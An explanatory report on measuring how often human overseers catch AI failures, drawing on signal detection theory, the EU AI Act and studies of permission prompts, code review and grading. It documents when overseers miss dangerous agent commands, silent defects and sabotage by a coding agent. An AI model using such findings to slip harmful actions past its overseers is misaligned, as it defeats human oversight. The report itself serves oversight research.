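# Estimating how reliably human overseers catch subtle or slow-developing AI failures

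## What it means for an overseer to catch an AI failure

Human oversight of AI means assigning people to watch an AI system or review its output, with the power to step in when something goes wrong. Much of the argument for letting AI systems read scans, sort benefit claims or write software depends on this oversight. Developers know that their tests miss some faults, and they expect a person to deal with those. How far anyone can rely on that person depends on the share of failures they catch, which varies a good deal with the kinds of failures they encounter.

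An overseer's catch rate depends on which errors reach her. Suppose a reviewer checks code that an AI system writes, and in a trial she catches 80 of 100 ordinary errors. Her employer then has her review code only after a set of automated tests, and wants to know what share of the errors the tests miss she will catch. That share may be lower than 80%, because the tests remove errors that crash the program or return an absurd total, and those may be the ones she found easy. If the tests would have stopped 70 of the 100, and she caught all 70, then she caught only 10 of the other 30, so one in three is a better estimate of her catch rate after the tests. Her rate could also be higher than 80% if the tests mostly remove small slips that human readers skim past. The direction and size of the change depend on how much her blind spots overlap with those of the tests, which can't be determined from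 the 80% figure.

### Overseer, failure and catch

An *overseer* is a person responsible for monitoring an AI system or reviewing its work, with the power to stop or correct it. A *failure* is an output or action by the system that is wrong or harmful by a standard fixed in advance, whether or not anyone notices. If only noticed failures counted, every overseer would score 100%. To *catch* a failure is to notice it, recognise it as a failure, and correct or stop it before it causes harm.

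The definition of a catch is deliberately strict. It excludes cases where an engineer notices something odd in a log but doesn't pursue it, or where a doctor finds a wrong dose the day after the patient took it, even though her finding may well prevent the next wrong dose.

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "control" for operational measures that act before or during a system's use, and "oversight" for governance and review after the fact. It treats live monitoring as an "active" form of oversight that requires some control. This distinction helps organisations assign roles, but it matters less for estimating a catch rate, as long as the estimate includes a deadline. Someone who reviews last month's decisions can still catch a failure that has not yet caused harm.

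### From a cue to an action that works

In the summer of 2025, researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany to work out what effective oversight requires. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report on the meeting in *Challenges of Human Oversight*. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) turned its results into a framework built on two activities, monitoring and intervention. Monitoring succeeds when the right information is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. Intervention succeeds when she has the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a workable action exists in the situation.

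To count catches, it helps to divide each one into six steps, all of which must occur: a cue exists, the overseer sees it, she recognises it as a sign of failure, she decides to act, she acts in time, and the action works.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) lists assumptions about oversight that the EDPS considers flawed, including that human operators will inevitably detect and address any anomaly. The assumptions concern the technology, the people, and how the two interact, and the report includes examples of such breaks at different points along the chain.

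Sometimes an overseer has almost no cue that something is wrong. The EDPS warns that flawed algorithms often produce subtle problems that can escape even well-trained users. For example, a hiring system that discriminates may produce a thousand rejections that each look reasonable on their own. In other cases the cue is visible, but the overseer is not looking. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone.

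An overseer can look at the evidence of a failure and still not recognize it. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly. This is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output because a machine produced it.

Overseers who recognise a failure may still let it pass. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories of support. Client advisers had formal authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, staff had volume targets, and many passed the notices on without proper review. Drawing on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024),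 the EDPS says overseers need "fitting intentions" as well as information, authority and a means of intervening. It reads Robodebt as a case where the intentions were missing.

Finally, an overseer needs enough time to intervene, and a car's fuel injection, to use Manheim and Homewood's example, runs too fast for anyone to supervise live. The overseer also needs the means to intervene. The EDPS describes the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots hesitated or struggled to override an automatic system that pushed the aircraft's nose down; two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. A system's design also determines what an overseer's action can achieve. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) distinguish set-ups in which a person can only halt the machine, which they call trivial monitoring, from those in which the person makes the final choice or takes part throughout.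 Halting works well when a program is deleting files, but it helps much less when a patient needs a correct diagnosis the same day.

None of this means that overseers are useless. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* also points to operators who successfully identified the errors of automated systems. The question is how often the whole chain holds, and probability theory gives the form of the answer. The chance of a catch, given a failure, is

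An overseer catches a failure only if a cue exists, she sees it, she recognises it as a sign of failure, she decides to act, she acts in time, and her action works. The probability of a catch is the product of the probabilities of these six steps, each conditional on the steps before it.

With invented but not outlandish values, 1,000 failures thin out like this:

| Step | Share that passes, among failures that reach the step | Failures still on course for a catch |
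|---|---|---|
| A cue exists | 90% | 900 |
| The overseer sees it | 90% | 810 |
| She recognises a failure | 80% | 648 |
| She decides to act | 95% | 616 |
| She acts in time | 90% | 554 |
| The action works | 95% | 526 |

Every step succeeds at least 80% of the time, yet the overseer catches about 53% of the failures. If the failures are subtle and only 30% leave any cue, with everything else unchanged, the catch rate drops to about 18%. Perfect attention and judgment would raise it only to 24%, because 70% of the failures leave no cue to notice. Manheim and Homewood make the related point that adding reviewers helps where people are merely fallible, but not where they lack the understanding needed to find that type of failure.

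The probabilities in the product are conditional, which is easy to forget when they come from different sources. A company's records may show that its operators act on 95% of the problems they recognise. If most of those problems were obvious, that figure is too high for a failure the operator is unsure about. An experiment that shows participants a flawed output and asks whether anything is wrong with it measures seeing and recognising, and perhaps part of deciding. Its result is an upper bound on the catch rate for the same failures under the same conditions, because the participants never had to find the right screen, persuade a manager or act before a deadline.

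### What a catch rate has to state

The *catch rate* is the share of a stated set of failures that overseers catch by a stated deadline. Written as a conditional probability, it is

C = P(catch by deadline T, given a failure from set F, overseer O and working conditions W).

A catch rate has a definite meaning only if it specifies the type of failure, who the overseers are, what time and information they have, and the deadline for catching the failure. "Our reviewers catch 80% of errors" could describe typing mistakes or security holes, veterans or new hires, two minutes per item or two hours, discovery before release or within a year. A usable version would be "Before changes went live, experienced engineers with 20 minutes per change and access to the test logs caught 60% of the logic errors that the automated tests had missed."

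The overseer in the formula need not be one person. Gaube and colleagues describe at least three layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report before it reaches the patient's file (real-time oversight), developers or safety officers watch for a decline in the system's accuracy over many cases (systemic oversight), and a compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties. The radiologist may be unable to see a slow drift in accuracy that is obvious to people who review the monthly figures. So the catch rate for drift is close to zero for a radiologist with a deadline of an hour, and perhaps fairly high for safety officers with a deadline of three months, provided that the harm done in the meantime counts as a miss.

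### Hits, false alarms and the threshold between them

An overseer who flagged every item would miss nothing, so a catch rate should be reported with a false-alarm rate. *Signal detection theory*, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out signals from noise, uses both. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treated the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs as a signal detection task, and Gaube and colleagues later treated monitoring the same way.

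The overseer scores a *hit* when she flags a failure and a *miss* when she lets one pass. She raises a *false alarm* when she flags a sound item and makes a *correct rejection* when she leaves one alone. The hit rate is the share of failures she flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items she flags.

The theory explains both rates by two properties of the overseer's situation. Imagine that each item gives her some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Failures give more on average than sound items do, but the two ranges overlap. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. The other property is her willingness to raise an alarm: how much evidence she wants before she speaks up. If both kinds of evidence follow normal curves of equal width, then

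d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into the point on the standard normal curve that has that proportion of the curve below it.

Suppose an overseer flags 60% of failures and 5% of sound items. Then z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.05) about −1.64, so d′ is roughly 1.9, which indicates a decent ability to tell failures from sound items. Now suppose the *base rate*, the share of all reviewed items that contain a failure, is 1%. Among 10,000 items, she flags 60 of the 100 failures and misses 40. She also flags 5% of the 9,900 sound items, which makes 495 false alarms, so about 11% of her 555 alarms are real. If each alarm takes 20 minutes to check, her colleagues will spend 185 hours to find 60 failures, and someone will eventually ask her to flag fewer items.

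What happens then is worth working out. Her skill stays the same, so d′ stays at 1.9, and only the threshold moves:

| Sound items flagged | Failures flagged | Alarms per 10,000 items | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 132 | 25% |
| 5% | 60% | 555 | 11% |
| 20% | 85% | 2,065 | 4% |

The same overseer can flag a third of the failures or more than four-fifths of them, depending on how many false alarms her workplace tolerates. The EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. This fear raises their threshold for flagging a failure without reducing their ability to notice one. A hit rate without a false-alarm rate is therefore an incomplete measure of how well an overseer detects failures.

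Subtle failures are harder to catch because they lower d′. An overseer who flags 5% of sound items will flag about 13% of failures when d′ is 0.5. When d′ is 0, she will flag only 5% of them, the same share as if she picked items at random. Urging her to be more vigilant would then raise her hit rate and her false-alarm rate equally, so she would need better evidence to tell failures from sound items.

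The theory works best when an overseer judges separate items one at a time. Someone watching a continuous process has no countable set of sound items, so false alarms per hour may be the more sensible measure. A hit is also only an alarm, and it becomes a catch only if someone acts on it in time and the action works.

### Why a safety case needs the number

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. When the argument includes a human overseer, it needs her catch rate, because

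harm passed on = failures × (1 − catch rate),

where "failures" means those that reach her, and each does about equal harm. If 300 failures a year get past the automated tests and the reviewer catches 80% of them, 60 get through. If her true rate on those failures is one in three, 200 get through. A safety case built on the first figure has understated the harm by more than a factor of three, even if every measurement in it was honest.

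Small errors in an estimated catch rate matter most when the rate is close to 100%. A drop from 50% to 49% barely changes the harm from missed failures, but a drop from 99% to 98% doubles it. The more a developer relies on an overseer being nearly perfect, the more precise the evidence of the overseer's reliability has to be. A single average is also inadequate when some failures do far more harm than others, since an overseer could catch almost all the minor failures and none of the disastrous ones.

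The two terms on the right can also move together. The EDPS worries that organisations may test less thoroughly because they assume human checks will catch the remaining failures. If so, an inflated catch rate increases the number of failures that reach the overseer and also understates how many get past.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law also treats human oversight as a defence against failures that other safeguards miss, like those that get past the tests in the reviewer's case. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, obliges providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in particular risks that "persist despite the application of other requirements".

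The provider must supply the system so that overseers can, as appropriate and proportionate, understand its capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control.

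That list includes most of the steps from cue to action. The article requires providers to enable overseers, but it doesn't set a share of failures that overseers must catch. At Dagstuhl, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg observed that the Act specifies little about technical design and leaves the provider to determine suitable measures (reported by Langer and colleagues).

The obligation does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under the product laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Technical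 standards may fill in some of the detail before then. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) described them as still under development. A draft on human oversight has since come out as part 3 of *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the edition of a European text published by DIN, the German standards body. Its public enquiry ends on 7 October 2026.

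## Starting from catch rates already measured

The quickest way to estimate a catch rate is to find a study that measured one for similar failures, then adjust that rate for the differences between the study and the case at hand. For example, a company that wants to know how often its engineers will stop an AI coding agent from running a destructive command has probably never measured this. But several researchers and companies have given people AI work with known failures in it and recorded how many they caught, and the company can use one of those results as its first estimate.

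The choice of starting figure matters because published catch rates range from about 6% to about two-thirds. The studies differ in what people had to judge, how visible the failures were and what participants knew beforehand.

### Dangerous commands in permission prompts

An AI coding agent writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. Many agents ask for permission before running a command, and the developer who answers is the overseer.

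The largest controlled measurement of how well people catch dangerous commands at permission prompts comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran in either case.

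The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. Anthropic tested auto mode, an AI classifier that allows or blocks each action without asking the user, on the same commands. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, and those who had already answered 50 or more prompts blocked it about 5% of the time. Fatigue can't explain the whole result, because even the early testers let about five out of six dangerous commands through. It may not fully explain the difference between the two rates either. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

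A developer at work might do better than the testers, because she has files of her own to lose and they didn't. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people careful. The substituted command also probably had little to do with the task, so it should have stood out more than a harmful command that an agent arrives at in the course of its job. It isn't clear whether a developer would do better or worse overall. It is also unclear how skilled the testers were, because Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in the text of its post and "paid developers" under the chart.

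The post gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier, so both figures are incomplete. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, included at least one block, but it doesn't report how many of those blocks were mistaken.

The result also supports a change to Anthropic's own product. The company paid for the study, built the classifier that performed better, and published the numbers in the post announcing that this classifier would become the default on most of its plans. The count of 143 may still be right, but Anthropic's stake in the result is a reason to want to see the list of commands, which the post does not include, and to have someone else run the experiment.

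Nobody appears to have done so yet. Press coverage such as Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) repeated the company's figures. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison accepted that people who must confirm every few steps stop paying attention, but pointed out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also asked for more independent confirmation, but of a different claim in the same post, about attacks that hide instructions in web pages and files.

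### Why a 97% approval rate is not a catch rate

Anthropic's post also reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in real use. That is a share of all prompts, most of which, as Anthropic notes, are probably for safe and routine commands. A catch rate is a share of the failures alone, so the 97% approval rate doesn't imply that people catch 3% of dangerous commands.

Take 10,000 prompts, of which users refuse 300, and suppose that 50 of the 10,000 are dangerous. The 300 refusals could include all 50 dangerous commands, which would be a perfect catch rate, or none of them. In general,

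refusal rate = base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate.

Knowing the refusal rate leaves three unknowns, but it limits how high the catch rate could be when failures are common. If 10% of prompts were dangerous, a refusal rate of 3% would mean that users caught at most 30% of the dangerous ones. If 3% or fewer were dangerous, users could have caught all of them.

Anthropic reads the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex, and notes that users refuse much more often, 39% of the time, when Claude Code presents a plan for approval. The higher rate shows that users are willing to say no, but it is weak evidence of how well they spot danger, since people reject plans for many reasons, including simply preferring a different one.

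Two other studies offer evidence of reflexive approval. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. These findings describe how people approve actions and don't include a count of dangerous commands.

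The approval rate also changes for reasons unrelated to vigilance. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put it at 93%, so the refusal rate fell from 7% to 3% by August. The approval rate alone can't show how much of that fall came from users becoming more careless, the agent proposing fewer bad commands, or a change in the mix of prompts. The mix may have changed because, by June, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

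### Overseers who expect trouble

The nearest independent comparison with Anthropic's experiment gave a much higher catch rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of tasks such as email, travel and purchases. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action as it came up. They blocked about 60% of the excessive actions, approving 96 of 238.

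These participants presumably knew less about software than Anthropic's testers, yet they blocked a share more than four times as large. They had some help. Before the simulated day began, each judged two examples in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. More than a third of the actions they saw during the day were excessive, and they answered only 18 prompts. They don't seem to have blocked more by refusing everything, because the agent still completed most of the actions its task required.

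A second group in the same study set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category. They blocked about 40% of the excess, compared with about 60% in the first group. Most of them picked "ask" for most categories and then approved the action when the agent asked. Both groups were recruited in the same way and the 18 actions were the same, so the different permission system lowered the rate.

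A browser game gives similar results, with far more data but far less control. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (scalex.dev, 2026), written by the game's developer, analyses more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. Players oversee a coding agent and approve or deny its commands under time pressure. The game warns them that some commands are threats, and about 34% of the commands are. When players make a mistake, they lose points and the screen freezes for a couple of seconds.

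Players missed about one threat in three, and the rate depended heavily on the type of threat:

| Type of threat | Missed |
|---|---|
| Obviously destructive, such as deleting every file on the machine | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the machine's settings | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running code from outside | 33.4% |
| Reading things the task doesn't need, such as stored credentials | 35.0% |

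Players did worst on a command that ran a script with an ordinary name. They approved it 64.7% of the time, even though the game displayed the script's suspicious contents in a log directly above the prompt. Most players either didn't read the log or didn't understand it.

Players also blocked many harmless commands. For three safe commands that the developer singles out, the false-alarm rates were 59%, 45% and 43%. He gives no overall rate, and these three are probably among the worst. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. A player could catch every threat without being very reliable, because an average run had about ten commands and so only three or four threats. Someone with a two-in-three chance of catching each threat would catch three in a row about 30% of the time.

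The developer says this is a game and not an academic study. The players chose to play, and one person may account for several runs. Some of the "threats" were open to dispute. Players approved 45.9% of requests to read a certain configuration file, and critics on the forum Hacker News objected that many developers keep no secrets in that file. Part of the missed third may therefore reflect disagreement about what counts as a failure.

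Even so, the contrast with Anthropic's result is hard to dismiss. Players of the game stopped about 88% of the obviously destructive commands, while Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of commands that the company calls clearly dangerous. The two sets of commands surely differ somewhat, but so do the conditions. The players knew that threats were coming and saw one every few seconds, while each tester saw a single dangerous command somewhere in a long run of harmless ones, which tends to lower detection.

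### Defects in finished code

An overseer reviewing finished work has more time than one approving single commands, and she can test the work, but she has no indication of where to look. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied this kind of review with 36 programmers. Six rated themselves beginners in Python, 23 intermediate and 7 advanced. Each completed six short tasks in which an AI agent wrote the code. The agent delivered correct code in two tasks, code with a silent defect in two, and code that visibly failed in the other two.

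A silent defect here is wrong code that passes the automated checks. In a billing task, for example, the agent's program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A visible failure made the checks fail and displayed a comment naming the problem. Participants had to pass the checks before they could submit their work. The researchers told them beforehand that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

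Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues write that participants "readily identified" the visible failures, but give no percentage. Recognition was probably close to universal, because a participant could hardly overlook a failed check that came with an explanation and blocked her from handing in the task. The contrast shows how much an explicit alarm helps, but it doesn't measure how well people spot obvious errors on their own.

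The researchers also traced where the search for silent defects failed. Participants did at least some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 cases. In 35 they produced evidence that exposed the defect, for example by running the billing program with a charge and an equal refund and getting a total other than zero. They recognised what the evidence meant in 30 of those cases and fixed the defect in 26. (They reached the other two fixes by different routes.) Most of the failures therefore came before participants had any evidence, because a silent defect gives no cue until the overseer produces one, and in about half the cases they did not. Once they had the evidence, they recognised and fixed the defect about three-quarters of the time.

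The six defects were far from equally hard to catch:

| Task | Silent defect | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Class timetable | Merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| Attendance | Drops members who attend more than one class | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Equipment log | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| Waiting list | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest made | 5 of 11 (45%) |
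| Class tags | Treats upper-case and lower-case duplicates as different | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) |

Nobody intended this spread, and it had not appeared in the pilot tests. People who design defects can evidently misjudge how hard those defects are to see. This is a reason for caution when a developer calls the failures in a test "realistic" or "subtle" without saying how many people caught each one.

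Beginners caught 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Participants' confidence was almost useless for telling whether they had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 reports that followed a miss (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence after a catch was only slightly higher. An organisation that estimates its catch rate by asking reviewers how sure they are will get a high estimate even if the true rate is low. Time spent was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

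The catch rate also rose during the experiment, from 10 of 36 in the first round (27.8%) to 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. Afterwards they aimed their checks better but did not check more often. One participant said that an unexpected failure in the first round suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Practice may have helped too. The first-round figure is therefore the better estimate for overseers who have no particular reason to suspect a hidden defect.

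A recent visible failure may have a similar effect for a short while. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. The 11 tasks came from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Very few extra catches in this smaller group would make the difference unremarkable.

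The paper doesn't report a false-alarm rate, which for this kind of work would be something like the share of correct programs that participants "repaired". At the low end of the range for code, *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026) reports that 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage by their coding agent, and that 56% accepted the malicious code even when a monitor warned them.

### Errors in an AI system's grading

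Outside programming, *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested whether experts notice when an AI system grades badly. The system scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, first scored 12 videos without help. They then saw the system's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the system's scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the system could be wrong and to verify its scores, but not that any had been altered.

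If a rating of 1 or 2 for agreement counts as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors. They also gave a 1 or 2 to 10% of the correct scores. This hit rate and false-alarm rate give a d′ of about 1.1, which indicates a real but modest ability to tell wrong scores from right ones.

Bigger errors were easier to catch. The experts caught 29% of errors that moved the score by two points, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, which swapped the best mark on the scale for the worst or the reverse. They caught 51% of scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. With only 26 valid planted errors in total, differences like these could depend on which errors happened to fall into which group.

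The true rate for subtle errors is probably lower. The researchers planted 34 errors but discarded 8, because the experts disagreed about the right score or because spotting the error required knowledge the video didn't supply. The 44% therefore applies only to errors that a careful viewer could verify from the video. In an example outside that group, a narrator placed DNA copying in the wrong phase of cell division, and all 12 experts accepted this as essentially correct when they scored the video alone. The AI system flagged the error, but if it had made the same mistake, these experts would probably have missed it.

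Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a problem without revising their ratings. The experts in their experiment revised 21% of their own ratings where the system's score was a planted error, and 17% where it was correct. Leaving a rating unchanged isn't necessarily a fault, because each expert had already given her own score and was right to keep it if it was sound. A sound rating is enough to prevent harm if her score is the one used. But if the system's score stands until someone overrules it, her disagreement prevents harm only if she acts on it, and the experiment did not include that step.

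### Choosing a figure to start from

The best evidence on what raises or lowers a catch rate comes from comparisons within a single study, where the participants and procedure stay much the same while the failure changes. These comparisons all suggest that people catch a failure more often when it is more visible. Programmers caught one silent defect 8% of the time and another 75% of the time. The graders' catch rate nearly doubled as errors grew from two points to four, and players of the browser game missed three times as many attempts to read stored credentials as obviously destructive commands.

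Comparisons between studies are weaker because several things differ at once. Anthropic's 13.6% and Yan's 60% come from different people who judged different actions with different preparation, and nobody can say how much each difference contributed to the gap. Averaging the published rates would be worse, because no single rate applies to all human oversight and the average would not describe any particular overseer or failure.

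It is better to pick the study whose failures most resemble the ones at issue, and then use the part of its data that fits best. For a reviewer who sees code only after it has passed automated tests, the natural choice is *Looks Fine to Me*, because its silent defects also got past automated checks. If the reviewer has no special reason to expect hidden defects, the study's first-round catch rate of 28% fits better than its overall rate of 39%. The first-round rate comes from 10 catches in 36 attempts, so sampling error alone makes anything from about 16% to 44% plausible.

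That range still understates the uncertainty, because it accounts only for different programmers facing the same six defects, and the reviewer will face others. If we treat the six as a random sample from a larger population of silent defects and use the catch rate for each, the 95% interval for the average catch rate is roughly 15% to 64%. Adding a dozen more kinds of defect would narrow this interval more than adding a hundred participants, which would barely change it.

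Comparing catch rates at the same false-alarm rate also helps, where the data allow it. Anthropic doesn't give a false-alarm rate for its testers, but suppose they refused 3% of harmless commands, the rate at which real users refuse prompts of any kind. Their d′ would then be about 0.8. If they had the same d′ but objected to 10% of harmless items, like the graders in the teaching study, they would have blocked about 31% of the dangerous commands. On that assumption, more than half of the gap between 13.6% and 44% reflects how readily people objected, and the rest reflects how well they could tell good from bad.

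| Study | Overseers | Failures to catch | What they knew | Catch rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One clearly dangerous command among an agent's permission prompts | That someone was evaluating them, but not on what | 13.6% (about 17% early, 5% after 50 or more prompts) | – |
| Yan, group approving each action | People without software backgrounds | 7 of 18 agent actions that exceeded the user's request | Had just judged examples of each category | About 60% | No rate, but most required actions went ahead |
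| scalex.dev | Players in over 40,000 runs of a browser game | Threats, about 34% of an agent's commands | That threats were present | About 67% (65% to 88% by type) | 43% to 59% on three harmless commands |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Silent defects in code that passed automated checks | That the checks covered only basic functions | 39% (8% to 75% by task) | – |
| *Coding With "Enemy"* | More than 100 developers | Sabotage by a coding agent | Some had warnings from a monitor | About 6%; with warnings, 44% did not accept the code | – |
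| Dong and colleagues | 12 people with teaching experience | Planted errors in an AI system's scores for videos | That the system could be wrong, but not that errors were planted | 44% (29% to 55% by size of error) | 10% |

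## Checking whether working conditions match

A catch rate measured in one setting can be badly wrong for another, even when the people are capable and the failures are similar. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles, for example, staff review requests for default judgment, in which a creditor asks to win because the person it is suing never responded. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited a random sample of 92 requests and found six with a defect that should have ruled out judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. The court had rejected none of the six. In an experiment using cases from the same court, law students rejected the case in 8 of the 11 reviews where it had such a defect.

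The students were new to the work, but the conditions favoured them. They had up to ten minutes per case, while court staff average about four. They filled in an explicit checklist of legal requirements, which the court's standard procedure lacks, and they had just finished 80 minutes of training. The numbers are small, and the study can't show which difference mattered most. The defects were also in creditors' paperwork, not in an AI system's output. Still, anyone predicting the court's rate from the students' would have expected the court to stop about four of the six bad requests.

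### How rare the failures are

Several of the starting figures in the last section come from studies in which about a third or more of the items were failures. An overseer at work may see one failure or fewer per hundred items.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) demonstrated it with an artificial baggage-screening task. When 1% of searches contained a target instead of 50%, people missed 30% of targets instead of 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Other researchers have since found the effect in searches for letters, skin lesions and driving hazards. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists trained radiologists and airport screeners among the people affected.

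This is partly because people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes most misses of rare targets to incomplete search, in which the person answers "nothing there" without having looked at the target.

When failures are rare, an overseer also needs stronger evidence to justify flagging an item. Suppose she wants to minimize total errors, counting misses and false alarms equally. Under signal detection theory, she should flag an item only if the evidence would be at least (1 − p)/p times as likely if the item were a failure as if it were sound, where p is the base rate of failures. That ratio is 1 at a base rate of 50% and 99 at 1%. She would therefore miss a larger share of failures at 1% even if her attention never slipped.

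Some of the effect may come from how people respond. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people sometimes get into the habit of pressing the "absent" key and press it too soon. This is a real danger for a developer who hits the same approval key all day, but a smaller one for a reviewer who has to write an assessment.

Rare failures are even harder to catch when the overseer has only a loose idea of what to look for. In one experiment in *How did I miss that?*, 12 people searched for specific items and broader categories of item at the same time. When the category targets were rarer, people missed 37.5% of them but only 5% of the specific ones. When both kinds were equally common, they missed 23% of the category targets and 9% of the specific ones. Overseers of AI systems often have broad instructions such as "stop anything unsafe", so a catch rate measured on one named type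 of error is probably too high an estimate for them.

The effect is also hard to undo. Wolfe's group tried seven changes, including pairing up searchers and forcing them to answer more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer raised detection of rare targets. They also raised false alarms, which suggests that they mostly made people readier to say "yes". Paying different amounts for different targets helps somewhat. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that this improved detection of rare targets, but that how common a target was affected people more than how much it paid.

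Wolfe's result can be used to estimate how far a catch rate measured with common failures might fall when failures are rare. The drop is better measured in z-scores than as a ratio of miss rates, since quadrupling the 40% that Yan's participants missed would give an impossible 160%. The hit rate in the baggage task fell from 93% to 70%, a drop of about 0.95 standard deviations, and the same drop would take Yan's 60% to about 24%. That is much closer to the 13.6% for Anthropic's testers, who each met a single dangerous command. The calculation assumes that people approving an agent's purchases respond to rarity as people searching images do, which nobody has shown, so it shouldn't replace a measurement.

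### Steady automation and divided attention

People also relax when a machine has been working steadily. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had participants carry out several flight-simulation tasks while automation handled another, and asked them to step in when it failed. Participants whose automation had constant reliability detected far fewer failures than those whose automation alternated between high and low reliability. The usual explanation is *complacency*, in which people with other things to do shift their attention away from the task that hasn't needed it. The problem largely disappeared when monitoring was the participants' only task, so the result tells us more about overseers who have other work than about those who only monitor.

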